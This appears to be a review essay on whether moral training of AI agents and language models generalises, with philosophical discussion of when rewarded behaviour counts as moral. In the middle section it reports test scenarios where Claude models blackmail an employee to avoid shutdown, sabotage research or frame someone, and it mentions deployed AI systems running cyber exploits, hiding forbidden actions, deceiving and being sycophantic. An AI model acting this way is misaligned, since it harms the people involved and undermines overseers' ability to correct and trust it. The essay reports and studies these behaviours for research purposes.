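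Anyone who trains a network to behave ethically relies on the training to carry over to new situations. This matters most for language models, because people give them tasks that nobody listed in advance. Researchers have tested whether the training carries over, but they define "new situation" in very different ways.

### From one game to another

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) gave a language model moral rewards like those they had earlier given to tabular agents. Language models are usually aligned using people's preferences between their answers, which leaves the values implicit. A written reward formula can be inspected and doesn't require anyone to collect preferences.

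The agent was Gemma2-2b-it, a small open model from Google. It was given a description of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and output a label that stood for cooperating or defecting, and PPO adjusted its weights according to the reward. As before, the deontological reward penalised defecting against an opponent who had just cooperated, and the utilitarian reward was the sum of both players' payoffs.

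In one experiment, the researchers first rewarded the model for its own payoffs until it played selfishly, then switched to a moral reward. The model unlearnt the selfish strategy. This is useful to developers whose model already behaves badly, but it only shows that behaviour can change within the same game. To test transfer, the researchers had the trained models play four other matrix games, and they report that certain moral strategies carried over to several of them.

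It is hard to tell whether a moral principle or just a habit of cooperating carried over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a model can satisfy both moral rewards by always cooperating, and the same habit will look moral in the Stag Hunt, where cooperation is again best for both players. Only a different sort of game would distinguish the habit from the principle, such as one where two players get 1 point each if both cooperate, 4 each if both defect, and nothing if their moves differ. A utilitarian should want both to defect, while a model with the habit would go on cooperating. The deontological norm would also hinder the switch to mutual defection, since someone has to defect against a cooperator before the pair can reach the better outcome.

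If one label always means "cooperate" during training, the model may learn to produce that label rather than to cooperate. Swapping the labels tests for this, because a model that has learnt to cooperate will change its answer. Tennant and colleagues included swapped labels in their tests, along with prompts unrelated to the game. *MoralReason* objects that the long training and the similarity between the games still make it difficult to prove that the model generalised.

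A model can also learn to play morally without rewards. Lu, Chen and Hansen (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, calculated the best moves in a sequential Prisoner's Dilemma for a selfish player and for a morally motivated one, then trained GPT-4o to imitate each. They describe the method as deliberately simple. It has the same weakness, since good moves in one game can fit more than one principle.

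A model that cooperates when it has nothing to lose may also behave quite differently when cooperation requires a sacrifice. A model trained on a purely moral reward has no selfish payoff to give up, but a model at work usually has a task that ethics can get in the way of. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) tested language models in the Prisoner's Dilemma and in a public goods game, where players decide how much to contribute to a pot that benefits everyone. The models often failed to act morally when doing so lowered their own payoff, even when the description made the moral stakes explicit.

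### From one dilemma to another

*MoralReason* tests transfer on written dilemmas instead of games. It uses 680 ambiguous scenarios from an earlier dataset, each with two options. In one scenario, the reader must decide whether to kill a wounded enemy soldier who can't fight now but soon will.

The researchers had Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4 choose an option in every scenario three times, reasoning as a utilitarian, as a deontologist and as a virtue ethicist. For the soldier, the utilitarian choice was to kill him and the other two were to refuse. The researchers used these choices as the correct answers, so "utilitarian" here means the option another language model chose when reasoning as a utilitarian.

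For reinforcement learning they kept only the 171 scenarios on which the theories disagreed, and used 119 for training and 50 for testing. They trained a separate copy of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on each theory. The algorithm was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to the same prompt, four in this case, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. The reward covered the reasoning as well as the choice:

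| Feature of the answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| Chooses the theory's option | +3 |
| Chooses the other option | −1 |
| Makes no clear choice | −3 |
| Uses words from the theory's keyword list | +0.3 for each, up to 2 |

A wrong choice can earn at most 1 point and a right one earns at least 3, so keywords can't make a wrong choice score higher than a right one. But the second part of the reward only counts keywords, so seven of them earn the full bonus whether or not the argument makes sense.

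The test prompt mentioned no moral theory. These are the best scores that the models reached on the 50 unseen scenarios:

| Training | Utilitarian score | Deontological score | Virtue score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.207 | 0.207 | 0.586 |
| Utilitarian | 0.964 | 0.014 | 0.022 |
| Deontological | 0.265 | 0.657 | 0.079 |

Virtue ethics failed to transfer. The model trained on it scored highest at the start, and its score fell during training. The researchers suggest that the model already leaned towards virtue ethics, which made further training ineffective. That might explain a lack of improvement, but a score of 0.586 left plenty of room to improve, and the existing leaning doesn't explain why training lowered the score.

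The other scores also need careful reading, because the formula starts with the share of each theory's options that the model chose, then exaggerates the differences and makes the three scores add up to 1. A utilitarian score of 0.964 therefore doesn't mean that the model chose the utilitarian option 96.4% of the time. Depending on a setting in the formula, the utilitarian model's scores could come from shares of 90%, 48% and 52%, or from shares of 90%, 5% and 14%.

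The researchers also used the test scenarios to pick the best point in training. This makes little difference to the utilitarian model, which peaked at the final step, 150. The deontological model peaked at step 75 and then got worse, so stopping at a point fixed in advance would probably have given it a lower score.

Part of the utilitarian result could arise without any weighing of consequences, if the model had simply learnt to prefer the second option or the more drastic one. The first option was the deontological choice in 74.7% of scenarios but the utilitarian choice in only 58.5%. If these percentages cover the whole dataset, the difference is about 110 scenarios, so the second option was the utilitarian one in at least 64% of the 171 scenarios where the theories disagree. In the paper's examples, the second option is also the more drastic one, such as killing the soldier or assisting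 a suicide.

The deontological result is harder to explain by a preference for first options. Virtue ethics favoured the first option in 71.5% of scenarios, almost as often as deontology did, so a model that simply preferred first options should have scored well on both. But the deontological model scored only 0.079 on virtue ethics. Its deontology score, though the lower of the two successful scores, may therefore be the better evidence that a model learnt something about a theory.

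### From giving advice to taking action

Anthropic's researchers have tested a much bigger change of situation on Claude, the company's family of language models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines agentic misalignment using tests that put a model in a fictional workplace with a goal, a set of tools and an unethical way to reach the goal. In one test, the model reads emails revealing that the employee about to shut it down is having an affair, and it can blackmail him. In the others, it can sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime.

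The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on similar scenarios in which the model behaved well. They then improved the answers by instructing the model that wrote them to think about its values, and removed the instruction before training. Finally, they trained it on ordinary conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice.

| Training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour, average of three tests |
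|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, good behaviour and discussion of values | about 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the advice, which contained no tools and no threats to the model, worked as well as training on 28 times as much data that closely resembled the test. The model trained on advice also did best on a separate automated audit, which covers a broader range of bad behaviour. Training on scenarios similar to the test improved test scores but not audit results. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training is risky, because developers lose a way to detect misalignment but remove little of it.

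Anthropic used this kind of training on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model it released. The model almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations very different from the test, it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching a model why an action is right often works better than showing it right actions. Their figures support this, but don't show that the advice format made the difference. In the last step of preparing the advice, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that step, misbehaviour was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. The data on similar scenarios never went through this rewriting, and unless both sets of answers do, the comparison can't separate the effect of the kind of situation from that of the quality of the answers.

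The researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories of AIs behaving well, few of which resembled the tests. Together these cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, and the improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning. One reason for using stories was that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a different name, so some of its good behaviour seems to have been tied to the character called Claude.

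In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended values before the usual training on examples of good behaviour. They found that two models trained on identical examples could end up with different values, depending on the documents. This is what one would expect if the same examples can fit several principles. For example, a hospital robot that has always stayed out of the ward at night could have learnt consideration for patients, obedience to the night nurse or avoidance of dark rooms.

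### Poor generalisation and successful fixes

Lindsey (2026), another Anthropic researcher, was more pessimistic seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The post describes a research team's plans, not an experiment, but it mentions that Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Developers had trained these systems extensively to behave well, so the incidents are evidence that such training does not reliably extend to everything a deployed model does.

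In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report more encouraging results. They had AI agents devise training methods for ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best methods reduced each failure on the benchmarks the agents worked with, on a held-out benchmark, and in multi-turn audits. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

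These findings are compatible with Lindsey's, because each fix targeted one failure that researchers already knew how to measure. Privacy violations, for example, had three public benchmarks, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026). Success on a held-back test shows that a fix for deception reduces deception elsewhere. That is valuable, but a model that deceives less may still do harm in a way that nobody has measured. The result on larger models shows that a training recipe can be reused, not that one model's behaviour carries over to new situations.

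### Which claims of transfer survive

The studies use similar words for very different distances:

| Study | Training | New situation | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennant and colleagues | One matrix game | Four other matrix games | Two players, each with two moves |
| *MoralReason* | 119 written dilemmas | 50 more dilemmas | The source and the two-option format |
| Chen and colleagues | Methods chosen on benchmarks for one failure | Another benchmark and longer audits | The failure itself |
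| Kutasov and colleagues | Advice to people in dilemmas | Dilemmas in which the model acts with tools | The choice between a goal and a norm |

Trained moral behaviour carries over to new cases of the same form, with exceptions. A language model can learn to make utilitarian or deontological choices in dilemmas it has not seen, at least when they resemble the ones it trained on. The evidence doesn't support the stronger claim in *MoralReason* that its models "internalize" a moral framework, since training failed for virtue ethics and a shortcut may explain some of the utilitarian success.

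Claude's training on advising people carried over to a different kind of task, acting with tools. This is the most impressive of the four results, because the two tasks have so little in common on the surface. However, it comes from one company's models and tests, and the researchers say they can't rule out harmful behaviour that their tests miss. They also don't expect the method to stop a model from learning to exploit faulty rewards.

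Showing a model many examples of good actions is not enough to make it behave well in general. Training on thirty million tokens of good behaviour barely improved Claude's conduct, even in scenarios very like the training data.

### When the habit and the principle disagree

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the ethical competence of language models, and found that most ask whether a model matches human judgements on carefully chosen scenarios. A model can pass such a test by repeating the behaviour it was trained on. To find out whether it has learnt a principle, a tester needs cases in which the principle requires the opposite of what the model did in training. For example, a hospital robot trained to keep quiet at night should wake every patient if the ward is on fire, but it will not do so if it has learnt only to be quiet.

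An experiment built on such reversals could test whether training on reasons helps a model handle new situations. Researchers would train copies of one model on the same night-time cases. One copy would see only the right actions, another the same actions with reasons, and a third the same actions with reasons taken from unrelated cases. The third copy would test whether longer, more thoughtful answers help even when the reasons don't fit. All the examples would need the same amount of editing, because unequal editing weakened the comparison between advice and similar scenarios.

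People who had not seen the training data would write the tests. They would start with reworded prompts and reordered options, then move to reversed cases like the fire, and then to tool-use tasks that the model can only complete by acting wrongly. The model must not have read about the tests beforehand. To ensure this, Kutasov and colleagues used models that had finished their initial training before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario. Before seeing any test results, the researchers would also have to decide when to stop training.

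The testers should score only what each copy does, not the reasons it writes. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so a well-written justification may reveal little about what produced the choice. If only the copy with matching reasons woke the patients, that would be strong evidence that models can learn a principle from reasons. If all three copies woke them, the original model could probably already respond correctly to a fire, and the testers would need a less familiar emergency.

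## When does rewarded behaviour count as moral?

A hospital robot that kept quiet at night but woke every patient in a fire would pass most tests of its conduct. Researchers could still disagree about whether it was acting morally. Most machine ethics researchers who build such systems assume it would be, because its actions meet the standard they set. Critics ask what makes that standard moral, and whether the robot also has to act for the right reasons.

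### A low bar for moral agents

Vishwanath and Slavkovik observe that machine ethics seems to rely on Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders's 2004 definition of a moral agent. Under that definition, an agent is a moral agent if and only if it can perform actions that can cause moral good or evil. The hospital robot meets this definition before any training, because it can already wake somebody. The definition gives people grounds for judging what the robot does, but it doesn't settle whether the robot behaves well.

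Knoks and Slavkovik treat the definition as a decision about how to use a term. They acknowledge that it may cover simple animals and agents that nobody could hold responsible. But such agents can still help or harm people, so it makes sense to design them to do more good than harm.

Researchers who study norms in groups of artificial agents stipulate that certain norms are moral, then judge how morally an agent behaves by how far it complies with them. This test is clear, but if a hospital drew up a bad list of norms, a robot that followed it would count as moral by definition.

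### Right, good and reasons

Knoks and Slavkovik look for a better criterion in metanormative theory, the branch of philosophy that studies what moral standards have in common with other standards, such as those of self-interest. In this theory, right and wrong are all-or-nothing, while good and bad come in degrees. The theory also distinguishes overall verdicts, which take account of everything relevant, from contributory considerations, which count for or against an action without deciding the matter.

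One example is a person who has promised to meet a friend for dinner and comes across a drowning child. Saving the child is right overall, but the promise remains a reason to go to dinner, which helps explain why the person feels the need to apologise afterwards. Moral standards also differ from those of self-interest, so an action can be best for the agent and still morally wrong.

They then work out which terms can apply to which parts of a reinforcement learner:

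| Part of the learner | Right or wrong | Good or bad | Fitting or unfitting | A reason for or against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An action in a state | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A policy | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A reward | No | Yes | No | Yes |

A fitting response is one that gets things right, such as giving money to Doctors Without Borders because people are dying. Giving the same money because most doctors have brown eyes would not be fitting.

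On this scheme, the hospital robot's first step along the long route is bad on its own, since it costs a point, but right if the long route is the optimal policy. Which policy is optimal depends on the reward function. If the robot is rewarded only for fast delivery, its best policy is optimal only in terms of self-interest. Knoks and Slavkovik therefore want a separate reward function for morality, so that the morally right policy is the one that maximises it. They admit that a single moral function still allows only one kind of moral reason, while people usually recognise several.

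A separate function for the moral standard matters more for judging an agent than for training one. Suppose one robot learns the long route from a single reward that includes a 4-point penalty for waking a patient, and another learns it from separate rewards for speed and quiet. Both behave the same way, and the hospital can apply the moral standard to either robot as long as it has a record of what the 4 points were for.

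The scheme also loses what was distinctive about fittingness. Knoks and Slavkovik call a learner's choice fitting if it belongs to the optimal policy. But if every sleeping patient is in a dark room, a robot that responds to sleep and one that responds to darkness will make the same choices. Both count as responding fittingly by this test, although only the first responds to the right thing.

### The verdicts on three systems

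Knoks and Slavkovik apply their criterion to three earlier systems. They credit Abel and colleagues with a "true" ethical utility function, which makes it meaningful to call their agent's behaviour moral. However, they object that the agent in Cake or Death learns only one of several morally optimal policies and has no goal besides acting morally. They also object that its policy is moral only incidentally, because it was chosen to maximise expected reward.

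The last objection fails because the ethical utility is the only reward in Cake or Death, so maximising expected reward there is the same as maximising expected moral reward. Abel and colleagues could add that an agent needs only one optimal policy. Their agent would have maximised any other utility function in the same way, but so would every other reinforcement learner in this field. The complaint that the agent has no other goal is fair for Cake or Death. The robot in their burning room does have an errand, but a single function covers both the errand and what the person values.

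Knoks and Slavkovik judge Noothigattu and colleagues' Pac-Man agent more harshly. They conclude that there is no principled basis for calling its behaviour moral, because the reward it learnt from demonstrations mixes game points with penalties for eating ghosts. Under the learnt weights, eating about 342 dots makes up for eating one ghost, which nobody who thought eating ghosts was wrong would accept as a moral standard.

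But the conclusion is too strong. The researchers' standard was that Pac-Man should not eat ghosts, and anyone can apply it by counting the ghosts he eats. The researchers could also use the ghost weight alone as a separate moral reward. Knoks and Slavkovik could answer that this works only because the researchers already know which feature is the moral one, and the demonstrations don't reveal that. This limits what an agent can learn from behaviour, but people can still judge the agent's conduct.

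Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' approach does best, because its separate reward functions leave room for different kinds of moral reason. Knoks and Slavkovik object that its ranking of values never changes, although keeping a promise might matter more than a child's welfare if, for instance, the child is only bored. A designer could write such exceptions into the rewards, but the ranking would then no longer represent the whole moral judgement.

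The other complaint is about "achievement", the agent's own task, which Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues treat as an ethical value. Knoks and Slavkovik think it belongs to self-interest, so an agent that ranks it above another value will sometimes act immorally. This doesn't affect the self-driving car described earlier, which ranked achievement last. Calling a robot's task its self-interest is also odd, though Knoks and Slavkovik do so only for illustration. Delivering medicine greatly benefits the patient who needs it, not the hospital robot, so a designer could reasonably rank that delivery above somebody's comfort.

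### Holding a system to account

An older criticism comes from Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), who argue in *Value Alignment or Misalignment* against relying on inverse reinforcement learning to give machines human values. People judge one another's actions by intentions, reasons, norms and what the person would have done in other circumstances. A robot asked why it is standing in a queue might say that it wants a ticket, or explain how queues work. But a robot that has only inferred preferences from behaviour has no stored reasons or norms that it could use to give such answers, or that people could correct after it acts badly.

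Knoks and Slavkovik similarly argue that we expect more explanation from a machine trained on human feedback than from a person. If a person serves us a vegan lunch because it seemed right to them, we may need no further explanation.

Arnold and colleagues illustrate the risk of learning from behaviour with a simulated shop. An agent can buy a trinket worth $60 to it for $30, or steal it and lose 100 points if caught. Buying is worth 30 points, so stealing scores higher on average if the chance of getting caught is below about 30%. A second agent that learns from the first one's behaviour will then learn to steal. A system that inferred norms from thieves would have the same problem, so the example is better evidence of the risk of bad teachers than of a problem with rewards. The accountability argument is that people could find and delete a stated norm permitting theft, but might not find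 the same mistake in a learnt reward. This argument is more convincing for a neural network than for a short list of weights like Pac-Man's.

A follow-up paper, *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance* (Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz, 2018), simulated a care robot that should give care only if the patient's latest signal was consent. The patient signalled only occasionally, and the state didn't record the latest signal. In each of 500 trials, a robot trained by inverse reinforcement learning on 30 correct demonstrations acted wrongly in 30–70% of steps. The designer could add the patient's current wishes to the state, but Kasenberg and colleagues argue that a designer can't know which parts of the past to record without practically knowing the norm already.

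That is a good general argument, but the experiment is poor evidence for it. The state did record whether the robot had given care at the previous step, so a robot that obeyed each new signal and otherwise repeated its last action would have complied perfectly. The learner couldn't find this solution because it had one feature for each state and none for actions, and in this small world any reward built from such features makes the same action best in every state. The robot could do no better than always giving care or never giving it, which is wrong about half the time.

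### An agent that learns reasons

One reply is to build agents that store reasons and act on them. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) describes an agent that delivers packages across a narrow bridge. The agent can knock people off the bridge by bumping into them, and people can also fall into the water by accident and drown unless it rescues them.

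The agent represents a reason as a default rule, which links a fact to an obligation but can give way to a more important rule. One rule says that if somebody is on the bridge, the agent must not push them off. Another says that if somebody is in the water, the agent must rescue them. The agent starts with no rules and learns them from a moral judge, which can be a person or a program. At each step:

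1. The environment supplies the morally relevant facts, such as "someone is in the water".
2. The agent finds the rules that apply and checks whether it can meet all their obligations at once. If not, it follows the higher-ranked rule, or picks at random if it has no ranking.
3. If the remaining obligations are all prohibitions, a filter removes the actions that would violate them, and the delivery network chooses among the rest. If there is a duty to rescue, a separate rescue network takes control.
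4. If the judge disapproves of the action, it names the obligation the agent should have followed and the fact behind it. The agent adds this rule if it is new and ranks it above the rules it had just followed.

For example, if the agent continues its delivery while someone is drowning, the judge replies that it should have attempted a rescue because someone was in the water. The correction then applies wherever the same facts hold, not just at that position on the map.

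Dargasz used a program as the judge, which taught the agent to put rescuing people above not pushing them. For comparison, another agent learnt from a reward calculated by ethical embedding. The table gives the results over 1,000 episodes:

| | Reason-based agent | Ethical embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Packages delivered | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Episodes with someone in the water | 631 | 874 |
| Successful rescues | 631 | 874 |
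| Pushes off the bridge | 44 | 0 |

The reason-based agent made fewer rescues, but this doesn't count against it, because it rescued people in every episode where they needed help. It often finished its delivery, which ended the episode, before anyone fell in. The other agent had learnt where the accident would happen and waited there.

The 44 pushes are more troubling. They all happened when the agent judged that its two duties conflicted, so it could cite a good reason for pushing. But the comparison agent showed that the pushes were unnecessary, because there was time to let the person on the bridge move on and still reach the one in the water. The reason-based agent couldn't consider waiting, because it treats the duty to rescue as permitting only the action its rescue network prefers in each state. Waiting for even one step counts as breaking the duty.

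The fixed ranking causes further trouble when the odds change. Dargasz started the agent in the conflict 1,000 times, with a 50% chance that a collision would push the person off and a 30% chance at each step that the person in the water would drown. The agent pushed someone 450 times and completed only 413 rescues. Dargasz defends the ranking because the judge doesn't know these odds, but Knoks and Slavkovik criticise the same inflexibility in Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' work. The agent is built on the philosopher John Horty's logic, but it doesn't use the version in which reasons can change the ranking.

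The judge and the agent can also agree on reasons but disagree on actions. The judge expected the agent to rescue whoever had fallen in first, but the rescue network had learnt to start with the nearest person. The judge also wanted the agent to keep off an occupied bridge, but the filter only stopped it from pushing people. A record of the agent's reasons would not show these differences, because the two networks learnt from ordinary rewards.

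Still, the rules provide some of what Arnold and colleagues wanted. People can read why the agent abandoned a delivery, and they can add a missing reason directly. But the agent can't explain why drowning matters. According to Knoks and Slavkovik, explaining that requires a moral theory, and a utilitarian and a Kantian would give different explanations while accepting the same rule. Dargasz sees it as an advantage that the agent doesn't have to choose between the two theories.

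In *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026) extend the design to almost any kind of AI agent. They argue that "flattening" the task and the norms into a single policy erases accountability. In their design, one module reasons about which kinds of action are permissible, the original agent chooses how to act within those limits, and a guard blocks violations. Their example is an AI therapist that must protect a patient's confidentiality but may need to disclose a risk of self-harm. They treat the system as if it were a moral agent without claiming that it is one.

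### What evidence can settle

Experiments can test some of this dispute. Researchers can check whether a stated reason controls an agent's conduct by hiding the relevant fact from the agent and seeing whether it acts differently. They could also give hospital staff two faulty robots, one with readable rules and one with a learnt reward, and measure how often the staff find the fault and correct it without causing another. If the staff did equally well with both, the accountability argument for explicit reasons would be much weaker.

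No experiment can settle whether a robot that complies without representing any reasons should be called moral. Two people could agree about what the robot does and what is in its program, and still disagree about the word. The definition should depend on what people need it for. Ward staff choosing between two robots mainly need to know how each will behave. Investigators trying to find out why a robot pushed someone also need to know which facts it took into account and whether it had a safer option.
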